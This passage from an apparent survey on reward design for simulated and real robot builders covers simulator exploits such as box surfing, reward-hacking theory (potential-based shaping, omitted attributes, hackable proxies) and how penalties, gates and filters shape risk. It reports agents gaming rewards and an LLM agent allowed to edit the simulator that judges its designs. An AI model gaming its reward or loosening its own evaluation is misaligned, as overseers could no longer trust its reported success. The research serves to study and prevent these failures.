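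Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. After 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" on it to the shelter. Someone standing on a real box cannot move it by pulling on it, because their feet push it back as hard as their hands pull it forward. The simulated agents moved by applying a force to themselves, even when they weren't touching the ground, and any box they grabbed moved with them. An agent could therefore move a box while standing on it.

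This error differs from the one that launched the can. The engine correctly calculated the effects of a force that the environment should not have supplied, so a shorter time step or a better contact calculation would not have stopped the surfing. One fix would be to let agents move themselves only while on the ground. Baker and colleagues instead describe how the hiders adapted by locking all the boxes before building their shelter, though teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

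The researchers did intervene against another strategy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later collection of similar anecdotes, reports that the first version of the arena had no outer boundary, and hiders picked up a wall and backed away from the seekers indefinitely, holding it in front of them. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty, which the original paper gives as −10 for an agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square. Carrying a shield is in itself a reasonable way to play, and hiders still ran about behind boxes in some of the original paper's simpler arenas, which had no walls or rooms.

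Hiders also learned to remove a ramp by pushing it into a corner at the right angle until it passed through the wall. According to Packt Hub's report on the study, seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Both tricks rely on faulty contact physics. In one simpler arena, Baker and colleagues penalised agents for taking objects outside, which would discourage hiders from removing a ramp but would not make it any harder to push one through the wall.

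### Machines designed by language models

In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to design small vehicles and walking robots from standard snap-together parts and to write programs to run the motors. Each robot had to cross an obstacle such as a wall, a gap or a narrow bridge. A design passed in simulation if, from each of three slightly different starts, the robot reached the goal in time and stayed upright. The researchers then built the passing designs by hand and ran them on a real course.

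The first simulator relied on published data and estimates for the parts. Fifteen designs passed in the simulator, but none crossed the real course in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears came out of mesh. When the researchers tested a friction pin, it gave way at 4.5 newton-millimetres of turning force, but the simulator's limit was 24.5. A real pin could therefore hold a 10-gram part about 46 millimetres out, compared with about 250 millimetres in the simulator.

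Nehme and colleagues warn that a simulator nobody checks against reality rewards agents for exploiting it. Their 15 designs worked only because the simulated physics was wrong, so they count as simulator exploits on a broad definition. They are milder than the vibrating bodies, though, because each would have been a sensible machine if its parts had been as strong and grippy as the published data implied. The agents may not have adapted their designs to the errors, since a simulator that is too lenient will pass weak designs even if nobody searches for its mistakes. In the later tests, the strongest agent passed with its first idea in more than half of its runs, which left little opportunity for that kind of tuning.

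One of the agents then revised the simulator. It asked for bench measurements and compared videos of the real runs with their simulated versions. It proposed and judged each change itself, and kept a change only if it also held on runs set aside for checking. With the revised simulator, 73 per cent of the designs that passed at the two easier levels also crossed the real course. When a design failed there, its agent watched the video and designed a replacement, and could first correct its own copy of the simulator. That raised the share to 93 per cent. On one course, for example, a robot with spoked wheels crossed a row of bumps in simulation but spun against a real bump. The agent lowered the friction of plastic on the bumps until the simulated robot failed too, and then found a design that crossed both the simulated and the real bumps.

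An agent that can edit the simulator used to judge its designs could make the simulated test easier to pass. Nehme and colleagues limited the size of each edit and accepted it only if the design that had failed in the real test now failed in simulation as well. An agent could still make the physics too favorable in some other respect, so the real test remained necessary.

Adding random variation, or noise, to the simulation is a common precaution. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of evolved robots, cites earlier work in which validated simulations with suitable noise narrowed the gap with reality. Noise helps against tricks that need exact timing, such as hitting two corners together at the right angle, but it helps less when a simulated value is consistently wrong. The first 15 designs had to pass when the start was shifted by 1 millimetre and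 when it was delayed by 50 milliseconds, but the tyres had too much grip in every case. In later redesigns, the researchers also varied uncertain physical values and motor strength.

### Is a simulator exploit a reward failure?

Lehman and colleagues report that William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with the physicists' energy model as the fitness function. The search placed every atom at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not ruled that out. The physicists corrected the model, but they ended the collaboration after the search found another impossible arrangement.

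Punch's reply can be generalized into an argument that simulator exploits are reward failures, because designers want a robot that works in the real world and a score calculated in a simulator leaves that condition out. Krakovna and colleagues consider the bug less important than the false assumption behind it, which they call a failure of abstraction. They point out that the same thing can happen without a simulator. A system that manages real traffic could exploit a software fault in the road network if its designers had assumed there were none.

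The opposing argument is that the scoring rule was sound. Distance travelled is a reasonable measure for a crawling robot, and on a real floor it would never have rewarded Cheney's robots for sinking into the ground. Every reward calculated in simulation also omits the condition "in the real world", so if that omission counts as a reward failure, the term no longer separates badly designed rewards from good ones.

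Krakovna took a position between these two when a reader questioned the categories in the DeepMind article. She treated capturing the idea of the task as a matter of design and making correct assumptions about the environment as a matter of implementation, so a designer can get the first right and the second wrong. Both belong to the specification, but separating them shows which part needs attention.

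Dharna and colleagues also separate flawed rewards from weak environments, but call the distinction fuzzy because the two together define the task. They sometimes classify a case by how it was fixed. For example, agents learning to fight battles in the game StarCraft II ran outside the area where they had control, and the game's own capable software took over and fought for them. The researchers fixed this by changing the area's boundary, so the collection lists the case under environments. If they had penalised the agents for leaving, it would have gone under rewards. The fix is a weak basis for classification, because the agents' behaviour was the same whichever fix the researchers chose.

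A better test is whether the same reward would still favour the behaviour if the physics were accurate. Sims's falling towers and Krcah's somersaulting poles would still score well, so they are reward failures. The twitching swimmers, the vibrating robots and the surfing seekers are model errors, because accurate physics would remove their advantage. An accurate energy model would also have ruled out the first arrangement of carbon atoms, which suggests a model error, but this case is harder to classify because the faulty model was also the fitness function.

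Researchers can approximate this test by repeating a behaviour with more accurate physics. *Panini* (2026), a search for new robot bodies, reports such a check on 200 designs. With stricter contact settings, the typical overlap between body parts fell to 0.25 centimetres, and the study concludes that its main results did not depend on poorly resolved contact. But the worst overlap under those settings was still 7.84 centimetres, so a few of the bodies deserve a closer look. Zhou and colleagues found that changing the physics from the start of an episode can alter the outcome even when no fault was involved. They therefore replayed the recorded actions and changed one setting 0.1 seconds before the suspicious movement. When they made the same change in 133 episodes without such a movement, no outcome changed.

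Which repair will last depends on whether the fault is in the simulator or in what is being measured. A penalty for implausible speed might have stopped the twitching swimmers, but the creatures could still have gained energy by moving just below the limit. Correcting the integration method removed the source of that energy. A perfect physics engine would not have fixed the problem of the falling towers, so Sims had to change what he measured.

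## Formal results on rewards that omit a condition

Sims did not discover that his score rewarded falling over until his creatures did it. Theory can expose some faults earlier, from the reward formula alone. Three papers each analyse a different mistake: adding a reward that changes which behaviour is best, leaving out something that competes with what the reward measures, and using a score that ranks two behaviours in the wrong order. None is about construction, and a building task can break some of their assumptions.

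### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing which policy is best. Their method starts with a potential Φ, a number that the designer assigns to every state, usually higher for states closer to the goal. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ then receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

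F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Discounting aside, the agent earns something for moving to a higher potential and loses the same amount if it goes back.

Most of the terms in the proof cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the total. The second step, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start) remains. If the potential is zero at the end, the extra reward changes every policy's total by the same amount, −Φ(start), so the policies keep their order.

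In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of teaching slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 at every step and earns 100 for reaching its goal. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, the bicycle earns 1 by taking a step forward and a step back. Without discounting, it can then earn more by going round in circles than by arriving. If the 3 comes from a potential, the step back loses an extra 3 and the round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything. Klassen also quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, whose learning agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius because they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. In the study by Hundt and colleagues, the robot that kept lifting and replacing the same cube was probably gaining reward from the same kind of loop.

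A flat bonus for holding a brick, like the 0.25 per step that Popov and colleagues used, cannot be written as a potential-based reward, γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a robot that holds the brick without moving stays in the same state, so its bonus would be 0.95Φ(held) − Φ(held), which equals 0.25 only if Φ(held) is −5. A brick left on the table earns nothing, so Φ(table) is 0. The robot would then get a reward of −4.75 for picking up the brick and 5 for putting it down. The actual bonus does neither, so no potential can produce it.

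A designer who wants to encourage lifting could instead set the potential at 0 for a brick on the table, 0.25 for a held brick and 1 for a stacked one. The robot then earns about 0.24 for picking up the brick and 0.70 for stacking it, and loses 0.0125 for each further step of holding it and 0.25 for dropping it. If it held the brick for ever, it would gradually lose all the reward it had earned by lifting. *Grasp-Oriented Non-Prehensile Manipulation via Learning a Graspability Field* (2026) uses a reward of this type to train a robot to push objects into positions where it can grasp them. The robot earns reward when the object moves closer to a graspable position, but gets no steady reward for keeping it there.

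Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy score best unless the designer knows more about the task. Some flat bonuses are still harmless. In the Lego study, a finished stack earned 1 at every step, so stacking remained the best policy despite the bonus for holding. If the stack had instead earned a single reward of 1 and ended the episode, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 could have earned up to 5 by holding the brick indefinitely. *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a 2026 study of rewards written by language models, warns that bonuses given at every step can favour delaying the end of an episode in this way. It adds that even a bonus the agent can collect only once may change which policy scores best.

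### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee depends on how episodes end. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that an agent can influence its final state, so a nonzero potential there gives it an extra incentive. The remedy given in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode.

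This rule can produce a large reward for a collapse that ends the episode. Suppose the potential is minus the number of blocks still missing from a six-block tower. With one block in place, the potential is −5. If that block falls off the table and the episode ends, the potential rises to 0 and the robot receives 5, whereas adding a second block would have earned it only about 1. The collapse brings no advantage overall, because a robot that completes the tower receives the same discounted total of extra reward in smaller amounts. But early in training, a robot can receive the large reward for a collapse long before it first finishes a tower.

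Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this prediction on a simulated agent crossing a small grid with a line of lava that ended the episode if the agent stepped into it. When they set the potential to the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, the agent died in the lava more than twice as often early in training. For the tower, adding a constant so that the potential counts the blocks in place instead of the blocks missing would turn the reward for collapse into a penalty. But completing the tower also ends the episode and would bring a similar penalty, which weakens the signal for success.

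The theorem also does not guarantee that an agent will find the best policy. In the same experiments, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest path around the obstacles than with no extra reward, while the straight-line potential brought no clear benefit. Both leave the best policy unchanged, so the difference came from how well the potential guided the search. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried rewarding progress without penalizing retreat, and none of the 20 agents trained that way learned the task. In the simulated pick-and-place task in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021), agents trained with potential-based shaping or no shaping did not reach the goal consistently. The best quarter of agents learned significantly faster with a form of shaping that offers a weaker guarantee.

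For a building robot, the most serious limitation of this kind of shaping is that it leaves the best policy unchanged even when the original reward is wrong. Li and colleagues' robot earned full reward for a tower whose top two blocks were in its gripper. Suppose they had added a potential of 1 for any state in which the hand is clear of the tower. The robot would earn about 1 for withdrawing its hand and lose 1 when the episode ended. A held tower would still score as much as a free-standing one, and letting go would still add a risk. Leaving the final potential at 1 would make release worthwhile, but it would break the condition that keeps the best policy unchanged. The designer needs that policy to change, so the main reward should include release.

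The classical theorem also assumes a fixed potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods in which the guidance changes during training and the original guarantee may no longer hold. This would matter to a designer who used a learned estimate of stability as the potential and kept retraining it during construction.

### When the reward drives an omitted quantity down

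*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The robot's reward counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the reward leaves out will be at its lowest possible value. If one of them were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that does count, and raise its reward, so the state could not have been the best available. This happens even though the reward does not penalise the omitted attributes.

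Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which the designer's overall satisfaction eventually falls below any given level. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either physically impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to do serious harm. The decline need not start immediately. In their example of a system that recommends content to users, the total value to the designers rises at first because the early tradeoffs are good ones, then falls as the system sacrifices more and more of what it doesn't measure.

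The first theorem applies to a block that overhangs its support. The overhang and the stability margin add up to half a block length, so any increase in overhang reduces the margin by the same amount. Optimizing a reward for reach alone will therefore use up the margin. Training can also remove material that provides a reserve of stability. The reward that Wang and colleagues designed includes a small penalty for the area of each block, and the average structure shrank from about 10 blocks to 5 or 6 as training progressed. They intended this saving, but any block that provided only a reserve of stability would have lowered the reward with no offsetting gain.

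Other omitted conditions do not compete with the reward. If a robot earns reward for every step its tower stands, optimisation will tend to make the base firmer even though the reward omits it. A wide, heavy bottom block may increase both height and stability. The theorem assumes a conflict over resources, so designers have to check whether their own task has one. The unlimited losses of the second theorem are also unlikely in a laboratory, because little worse can happen to a tower of toy bricks than falling down. Both theorems also describe a robot that can get arbitrarily close to the highest possible reward, and the robots that stopped at holding a brick never did so.

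Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to let the robot pursue its reward only in ways that leave the omitted attributes unchanged. For the overhanging block, this would forbid any further reach, so it is safe but of little use. The second is to keep revising the reward so that at each stage it covers the attributes that matter most to the designer, relative to the resources they use. A third theorem shows that small improvements in such a reward also benefit the designer, provided that the robot doesn't waste resources. For instance, the designer can reward reach while a structure has plenty of margin, then switch to rewarding margin as it runs low. This requires the designer to measure the margin, and a designer who can do that could more simply include it in the reward from the start.

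### An overhang at the edge of collapse

Most building simulations test for stability, but only as pass or fail. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, such a test sets the lowest possible value of the stability margin at zero. A reward for reach still gives the robot an incentive to reduce the margin to that value.

Suppose a robot can choose any overhang and earns reward in proportion to reach. Overhangs of 0.30 and 0.49 block lengths both pass the test, so the robot chooses 0.49. If it then places the block 0.04 block lengths too far out, an ordinary error for a real robot, the block topples.

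Near the tipping point, a small increase in planned overhang makes a real structure much more likely to fall. Suppose the placement error is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.04 block lengths too short to 0.04 too far. A planned overhang of 0.46 never topples. Increasing it to 0.49 gains 0.03 of reach in the simulator, but the real structure topples whenever the block lands more than 0.01 too far, which is 37.5 per cent of the time. If a structure contains five such overhangs with independent errors, and any one of them can bring it down, it will survive about 10 per cent of the time.

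Better optimisation makes this worse. A poorly trained policy might leave a block at 0.35 because it hasn't found anything better, and the accidental margin would protect the structure. As the policy improves, that margin shrinks. The limiting case is the classical stack of overhanging blocks, which has no margin at any level. In practice, the limited choice of placements may keep a policy away from the exact edge. Wang and colleagues' program samples five positions along each line of contact, and the furthest stable one may leave some margin, depending on where the samples fall.

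The simplest correction is to lower the overhang limit. A test that rejects any overhang above 0.41 of a block length leaves enough room for the largest error Wang and colleagues measured, 0.09. The robot will then build at 0.41, as close to the limit as before, but the limit is now safe. This reduces reach by 0.08 of a block length. A designer can also reward margin directly, but must then decide how much reach to give up for a given amount of safety.

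### Scores that rank behaviours in the wrong order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a designer can safely optimise a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true objective. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order from the true reward. If a proxy is unhackable, improving its score can never make the true result worse.

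The paper illustrates the definition with a cleaning robot, and the example shows that a designer can sometimes leave something out of the reward safely. The robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers the latter. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never makes the result worse for the owner.

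Small differences in value can change this. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy prefers a clean attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to a clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, roughly, omissions are harmless if everything left out matters less in total than any single thing that remains. A construction reward that omits balance, friction or release does not meet this condition, because each matters as much as reaching the target.

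Their main theorem is much stricter. If the robot may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The proxy that ignores the kitchen is then hackable. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. One that cleans the attic 90 per cent of the time, and always cleans the kitchen, scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9. Because the probabilities can be finely adjusted, a policy can lose a little of what the proxy counts while gaining a lot of what it ignores. The theorem still holds after excluding policies with low proxy scores or policies that act very randomly. For a finite list of policies, at least one useful unhackable proxy always exists, but it may not be the one the designer wrote.

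In the cleaning example, a clean attic has some value even if the kitchen is dirty, but a bridge that reaches its target and then falls has none. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a tower that is in position and free of the gripper, and the proxy is 1 for any tower in position. If actions had deterministic outcomes, this proxy would be unhackable, because any tower that earns the true reward also earns the full proxy reward. It would still be a poor reward, since it gives the same score to a tower the gripper is still holding in position, a tie that Skalse and colleagues' definition permits.

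When letting go might topple the tower, the proxy favours holding on instead of scoring the two policies equally. If the tower survives release 95 per cent of the time, a robot that lets go scores 0.95 by either measure, while a robot that holds on scores 1 by the proxy and 0 by the true reward. The proxy is now hackable, and its optimal policy is to hold on, as Li and colleagues' robot learned to do. A designer who checks a reward only on perfectly executed examples would miss this.

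Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if no learning algorithm would ever find the two policies that the proxy misranks, and a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. They also treat the proxy and the true reward alike, although a good behaviour that scores badly is usually less worrying than a bad one that scores well. They suggest limiting the policies available to the agent, limiting how hard it optimises, or checking the trained policy before using it.

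*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. It suits construction well. When people stack blocks by hand, towers in the right position are usually free-standing, so position is a reasonable proxy. A robot that holds its tower in place would count as hacking, because it gets a higher proxy score than people do but a lower true reward. If the proxy slightly misranks policies that all build better than people, that would not count as hacking.

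### Conditions that nobody can list in full

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued that nobody can list every condition that even an everyday action depends on, and called this the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowing boat, for example, a person needs unbroken oars that fit the rowlocks, and the boat must not leak or be chained to the bank. However long the list becomes, someone can think of another obstacle. A designer who responds to these results by trying to add every missing condition to a reward for placing a block faces the same problem. The block must be intact and free of grease, the table must be level, the block below must not have shifted, and the gripper's cable must not catch on the tower.

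McCarthy proposed that a reasoning program should assume nothing unusual stands in the way unless it has evidence to the contrary, much as people do. This assumption is less safe for an agent that learns from reward, because the highest scores may be in unusual situations, such as the flipped Lego brick, which hardly anyone would have thought to rule out.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing rewards to writing contracts. Contracts have gaps because foreseeing and describing every eventuality is impossible or too expensive, and because the parties sometimes plan to renegotiate once they know more. The paper suggests that perfect reward specification is also routinely impossible, and that researchers should design with this in mind. This supports Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to keep revising the reward, though a robot does not know what the reward was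 meant to achieve and so cannot fill the gaps in good faith.

Designers can avoid part of the problem by rewarding the result. If the reward depends on whether the structure is still standing ten seconds after the robot has withdrawn, the robot loses it whenever a slippery joint, an off-centre block or a careless release brings the structure down, even if the designer didn't anticipate that fault. In simulation, this works only for the physics that the simulator includes, and a structure that stands for ten seconds may still fall when knocked. The robot may also succeed too rarely to learn from such a reward.

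### Penalty, termination, gate and filter

Once designers have identified a condition, they still have to decide how to encode it. Suppose a robot has a standing structure and can either stop or add one last block. The block earns r = 0.2 if the structure stands and brings it down with probability p. The four encodings lead the robot to accept very different risks:

| Encoding | Collapse risk the robot accepts for the last block |
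|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 for collapse, with earlier reward kept | Up to 17% |
| Termination on collapse, with earlier reward kept and no penalty | Any risk short of certain collapse |
| Gate that pays all reward only if the structure stands | Up to 17% if the robot has 1 at stake, 5% if it has 4 |
| Filter that forbids unstable placements | None that the test detects, any that it misses |

If adding a block earns a reward r of 0.2 and toppling the structure incurs a penalty of 1, the average return is 0.2(1 − p) − p, where p is the chance of toppling it. This is positive if p is below r/(r + 1), or about 17 per cent. Most designers would consider that risk reckless, but they may not notice it because a penalty five times the reward looks severe. Lowering the accepted risk to 1 per cent takes a penalty of 19.8. A beginner that topples the structure in a fifth of its attempts would then lose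 3.8 per attempt on average and soon learn not to build at all. *DASH* (2021), a system that trains a simulated hand, avoids some of this difficulty by penalizing drops in a separate test. The simulation removes the table and pulls the object downwards for about 0.4 seconds, and the hand loses 15 for each control step if it has dropped the object. This tests the firmness of the grip directly, before the robot starts building a tower.

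**Termination** after a collapse removes only the reward the robot could still have earned. Suppose the robot can place a block in a risky position for a reward of 0.2 or a safe one for 0.1, and expects a further 0.8 from later blocks. It will take the risky position if the chance of collapse is below 10 per cent. For the last block, it will accept up to 50 per cent. The robot therefore accepts a higher risk of collapse as the structure nears completion. If the reward is negative at every step until the task is finished, termination can encourage collapse. A robot that needs 20 more steps at −1 each could avoid a total penalty of 20 by knocking the structure over.

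With a **gate**, the robot also risks the reward it has already earned. If it stops, it keeps that reward, R. If it adds the block, it gets R + r with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise. Adding the block is worthwhile only if p is below r/(R + r), which is 17 per cent when R is 1 and 5 per cent when R is 4. The robot therefore takes less risk as the structure grows, without the designer having to adjust a penalty. Nair and colleagues' agent, which stopped after adding one block, faced a similar incentive.

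Gates also help with single movements. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021), a study of stacking objects of various shapes, the simulated robot receives a bonus for closing its gripper only when it is very close to the object, so it can't earn the bonus by closing the gripper elsewhere. The last stage of that reward requires the robot to move its gripper away and leave the objects stacked. *DASH* gives a reward of 5 for each step in which the hand has the object close to its destination, and a further 20 for releasing it there. If the hand could collect the 20 only once, holding the object near its destination for four steps would earn as much, so a gate in the right place can still offer too small a reward.

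A filter takes the decision away from the robot, so the size of the reward no longer matters. It also speeds up learning, because the robot doesn't try placements that are bound to fail. But a robot that never experiences a collapse gets no warning that it is close to one. A filter can also be too strict. If it required stability after every placement, it would forbid an arch that needs temporary support. A robot can also build itself into a position where the filter allows no further move, at which point Wang and colleagues' program ends the episode.

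A filter is only as reliable as its test, and optimisation favours the unstable placements that the test wrongly passes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 possible placements are unstable and the test wrongly passes 1 per cent of those, or three. A robot choosing at random from the placements that passed would pick one of the three less than once in 200 attempts. But a robot rewarded for reach chooses the placement that extends furthest, and the unstable placements most likely to pass are the ones just beyond the tipping point, so it could pick one of the three every time.

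## Experiments that change the reward of a building agent

The clearest way to find out how a reward affects what an agent builds is to change the reward while keeping the task, blocks and training method the same. Researchers who study construction have seldom done this. A harder task usually needs a new reward and often a new training method, so it is difficult to tell which change affected the result.

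### The price of glue

The tasks that Bapst and colleagues set their simulated builders look at first like an experiment on prices. An agent can make any block sticky, and the cost of these unbreakable bonds varies from task to task:

| Task | What earns reward | Cost of each sticky block |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 1 for each block that fills at least 90 per cent of an outline of its own size | 0.5 |
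| Connecting | 1 for each of three raised targets that a block touches | 0 |
| Covering | 1 for each metre of obstacle sheltered from above | 2 |
| Covering Hard | As in Covering, with a limited supply of blocks and more crowded obstacles | 0.5 |

In all four tasks, if a block touches an obstacle, the episode ends and the agent loses all reward for that episode. The blocks have 20 seconds to settle after each placement before the simulator calculates the score.

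A single sticky block can hold up a structure that would otherwise fall. All the blocks are 0.7 metres high, and their widths range from 0.7 to 3.5 metres. Suppose an agent lays a large block on the floor, puts a small one on the middle of it, and rests a second large block on top so that it is flush with the small block on one side and sticks out on the other. Without glue, the top block falls, because its centre of mass is 1.05 metres beyond the edge of its support. If the small block is sticky, the three become one piece. Their joint centre of mass is then 0.64 metres from the middle of the base, which extends 1.75 metres each way, so the structure stands. Using the sticky block carries no penalty in Connecting, but in Covering the penalty equals the reward lost by leaving 2 metres of obstacle uncovered.

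In Silhouette, agents copied outlines that included towers and inverted pyramids, some of which might not have stood without glue. The best agent averaged 4.15 points, compared with 3.42 for a hand-written rule that glued a block only when its centre of mass had no support underneath. In Connecting, the better agents built efficient stacks up to the targets, while weaker ones piled blocks at the sides of the scene and never reached the middle. In Covering, where Bapst and colleagues consider the penalty for glue too high to make it worth using, the best agents discovered arches. In Covering Hard, agents had to choose between losing reward by using glue and building arches, which use more of the limited blocks. Letting the agent look ahead by simulating possible moves raised its typical reward on the hardest scenes of that task from 3.60 to 4.61.

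The arches in Covering may come from the task itself rather than from the high penalty for glue. Covering requires a roof over obstacles that no block may touch, and an arch is a good solution whatever the penalty. Connecting requires only contact with three points. The tasks also differ in their obstacles and their supply of blocks, and the design of the agent mattered even when the reward stayed the same. On the hardest scenes, agents that positioned each block relative to another block received up to 2.4 times as much reward as agents that used fixed coordinates. Isolating the effect of the penalty would require running one task with several penalties and counting the sticky blocks.

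Wang and colleagues object to the design of the Connecting task as well as to the adhesive. They say the design often leads to similar umbrella-like structures, but they do not attribute these to the glue. In training, the three targets are always at the same height above the obstacles, so a trunk with a canopy is a natural solution to every scene. Free glue probably makes the canopy easier to build, since it can stick out without a counterweight, but targets at different heights might have produced other shapes even with free glue.

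Penalising glue in the reward would not make the results carry over to dry stacking. With a penalty of 0.5 points per sticky block, an agent in the Connecting task would still use one whenever doing so gained it a target worth 1 point. With a penalty of 2 points, it would use one only to gain all three targets. The agent would use less glue, but each glued joint would still be unbreakable, so the agent would not learn how much a joint can bear. One such joint in the right place can hold up a structure that no real adhesive could. For dry stacking, the designer has to remove the glue from the simulator, as Wang and colleagues did.

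### A bridge judged by its surface

*Learning to Design and Construct Bridge without Blueprint* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated builder that had to bridge a gap of random width between two cliffs with up to seven identical blocks. Only gravity and contact held the blocks in place. At each of 30 steps, the policy chose a block and a position for it. The simulator moved the block there directly and let everything settle before calculating the reward. Because the simulation had no arm or hand, the agent could not earn reward by holding up part of the structure.

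To judge the bridge, the simulator projects rays downwards at points across the gap and measures the height of whatever they hit. A point passes if the surface there is at least one block's thickness above the cliff tops. Let c be the fraction of points that pass. The reward at each step is

R = 0.05c + 0.1S + 1.5F + 0.1M

where S, F and M are all zero until every point passes. After that, S is 1, and the other two terms are

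F = max(0.1 − total change in height along the surface, 0)

M = 1 − (number of blocks in the gap)/7

The flatness term F adds up every rise and fall between neighbouring points, so a level surface receives the full 0.1. The term M rewards the agent for leaving blocks unused.

These weights make completion far more valuable than progress. An agent that has covered nine-tenths of the gap earns 0.045 per step, while a complete, level bridge of seven blocks earns 0.30. Saving one block adds only about 0.014. If the heights are in metres, a bump 1 centimetre high reduces the reward by 0.03, because the surface rises and falls again, so a smooth deck adds about as much reward as saving two blocks. The agent also has little reason to risk a finished bridge, since removing a spare block raises the expected reward only if the chance of losing the bridge for the rest of the episode is below about 5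 per cent.

The trained policy behaved much as expected from the formula. For a narrow gap it laid a single block across. For wider ones it stood blocks upright in the gap as piers and laid others across them. It sometimes turned a badly placed block to level the surface, and in one example it put up a pier that the bridge didn't need, then removed it. The best policy succeeded in 87 per cent of training attempts at long bridges that needed all seven blocks. Three training runs averaged 80.3 per cent success when tested on 100 wide gaps.

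This result also depended on the mix of gaps used in training. Li, Kong and colleagues began with mostly easier gaps and increased the share of wide ones as the agent improved. When they kept the same reward but trained mainly on wide gaps from the start, the agent made almost no progress in its first 10 million steps and ended with a low success rate.

In the physical trial, a Kinova arm with a wrist-mounted camera followed the policy's instructions to build bridges from blocks 12 centimetres long and 5 centimetres thick. The bridges crossed gaps of 10, 22 and 32 centimetres. The widest gap was about 2.7 block lengths, whereas training had included gaps of up to 3.5. The researchers do not report how many attempts the robot made, so the trial shows that the designs can stand in reality, but not how reliably.

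### What a height test leaves out

The height test never puts any weight on the bridge, although a bridge normally has to carry something. A deck block lying across the top of a pier like the bar of a T, with 3.5 centimetres projecting on each side, passes because it balances and has the right height. A load at one end will tip the block over if it exceeds about 71 per cent (2.5/3.5) of the block's own weight, unless a neighbouring block holds it in place. If the joints between deck blocks are above the piers instead, each block is supported at both ends and can carry much more.

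The height and flatness terms give both designs the same reward. The reward for saving material may favour the stronger design by chance. Three deck blocks can cross a 32-centimetre gap with their joints on two piers, using five blocks in total, whereas a row of three Ts takes six. With other blocks or another gap, the design that uses less material could be the weaker one.

The test can also miss a hole narrower than the distance between two rays. It cannot distinguish a bridge from a pile of blocks that fills the gap, so a designer who wants water or traffic to pass underneath would have to add that requirement. It does not measure how close the structure is to falling. Adding a load to the simulation would partly address this, because a bridge that can hold a weight in several positions has some margin against tipping, at least under forces of that kind.

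### Paying only for a finished bridge

A year later, some of the same researchers removed almost all of these terms in *Learning Design and Construction with Varying-Sized Materials via Prioritized Memory Resets* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2022). The agent earned 0.1 for each step at which a bridge passed the height test and nothing otherwise, so it no longer earned a reward for a partial bridge, a level surface or an unused block.

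This reward has fewer terms to get wrong, but it captures fewer preferences. In one task, the agent found two bridges for the same gap, one using six blocks and one using all seven. The older reward would have favoured the six-block bridge directly. Under the new one, the agent benefits from using fewer blocks only if it finishes sooner, gaining 0.1 for each step saved. The new reward also doesn't penalise bumps, as long as the whole surface is high enough.

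The task had also become harder, since the seven blocks now came in different lengths. With the earlier training method, the agent failed completely. The researchers therefore saved partly built structures from earlier attempts and started some new episodes from them. They chose the states where the agent's prediction was most wrong, measured by

|r + γV(s′) − V(s)|

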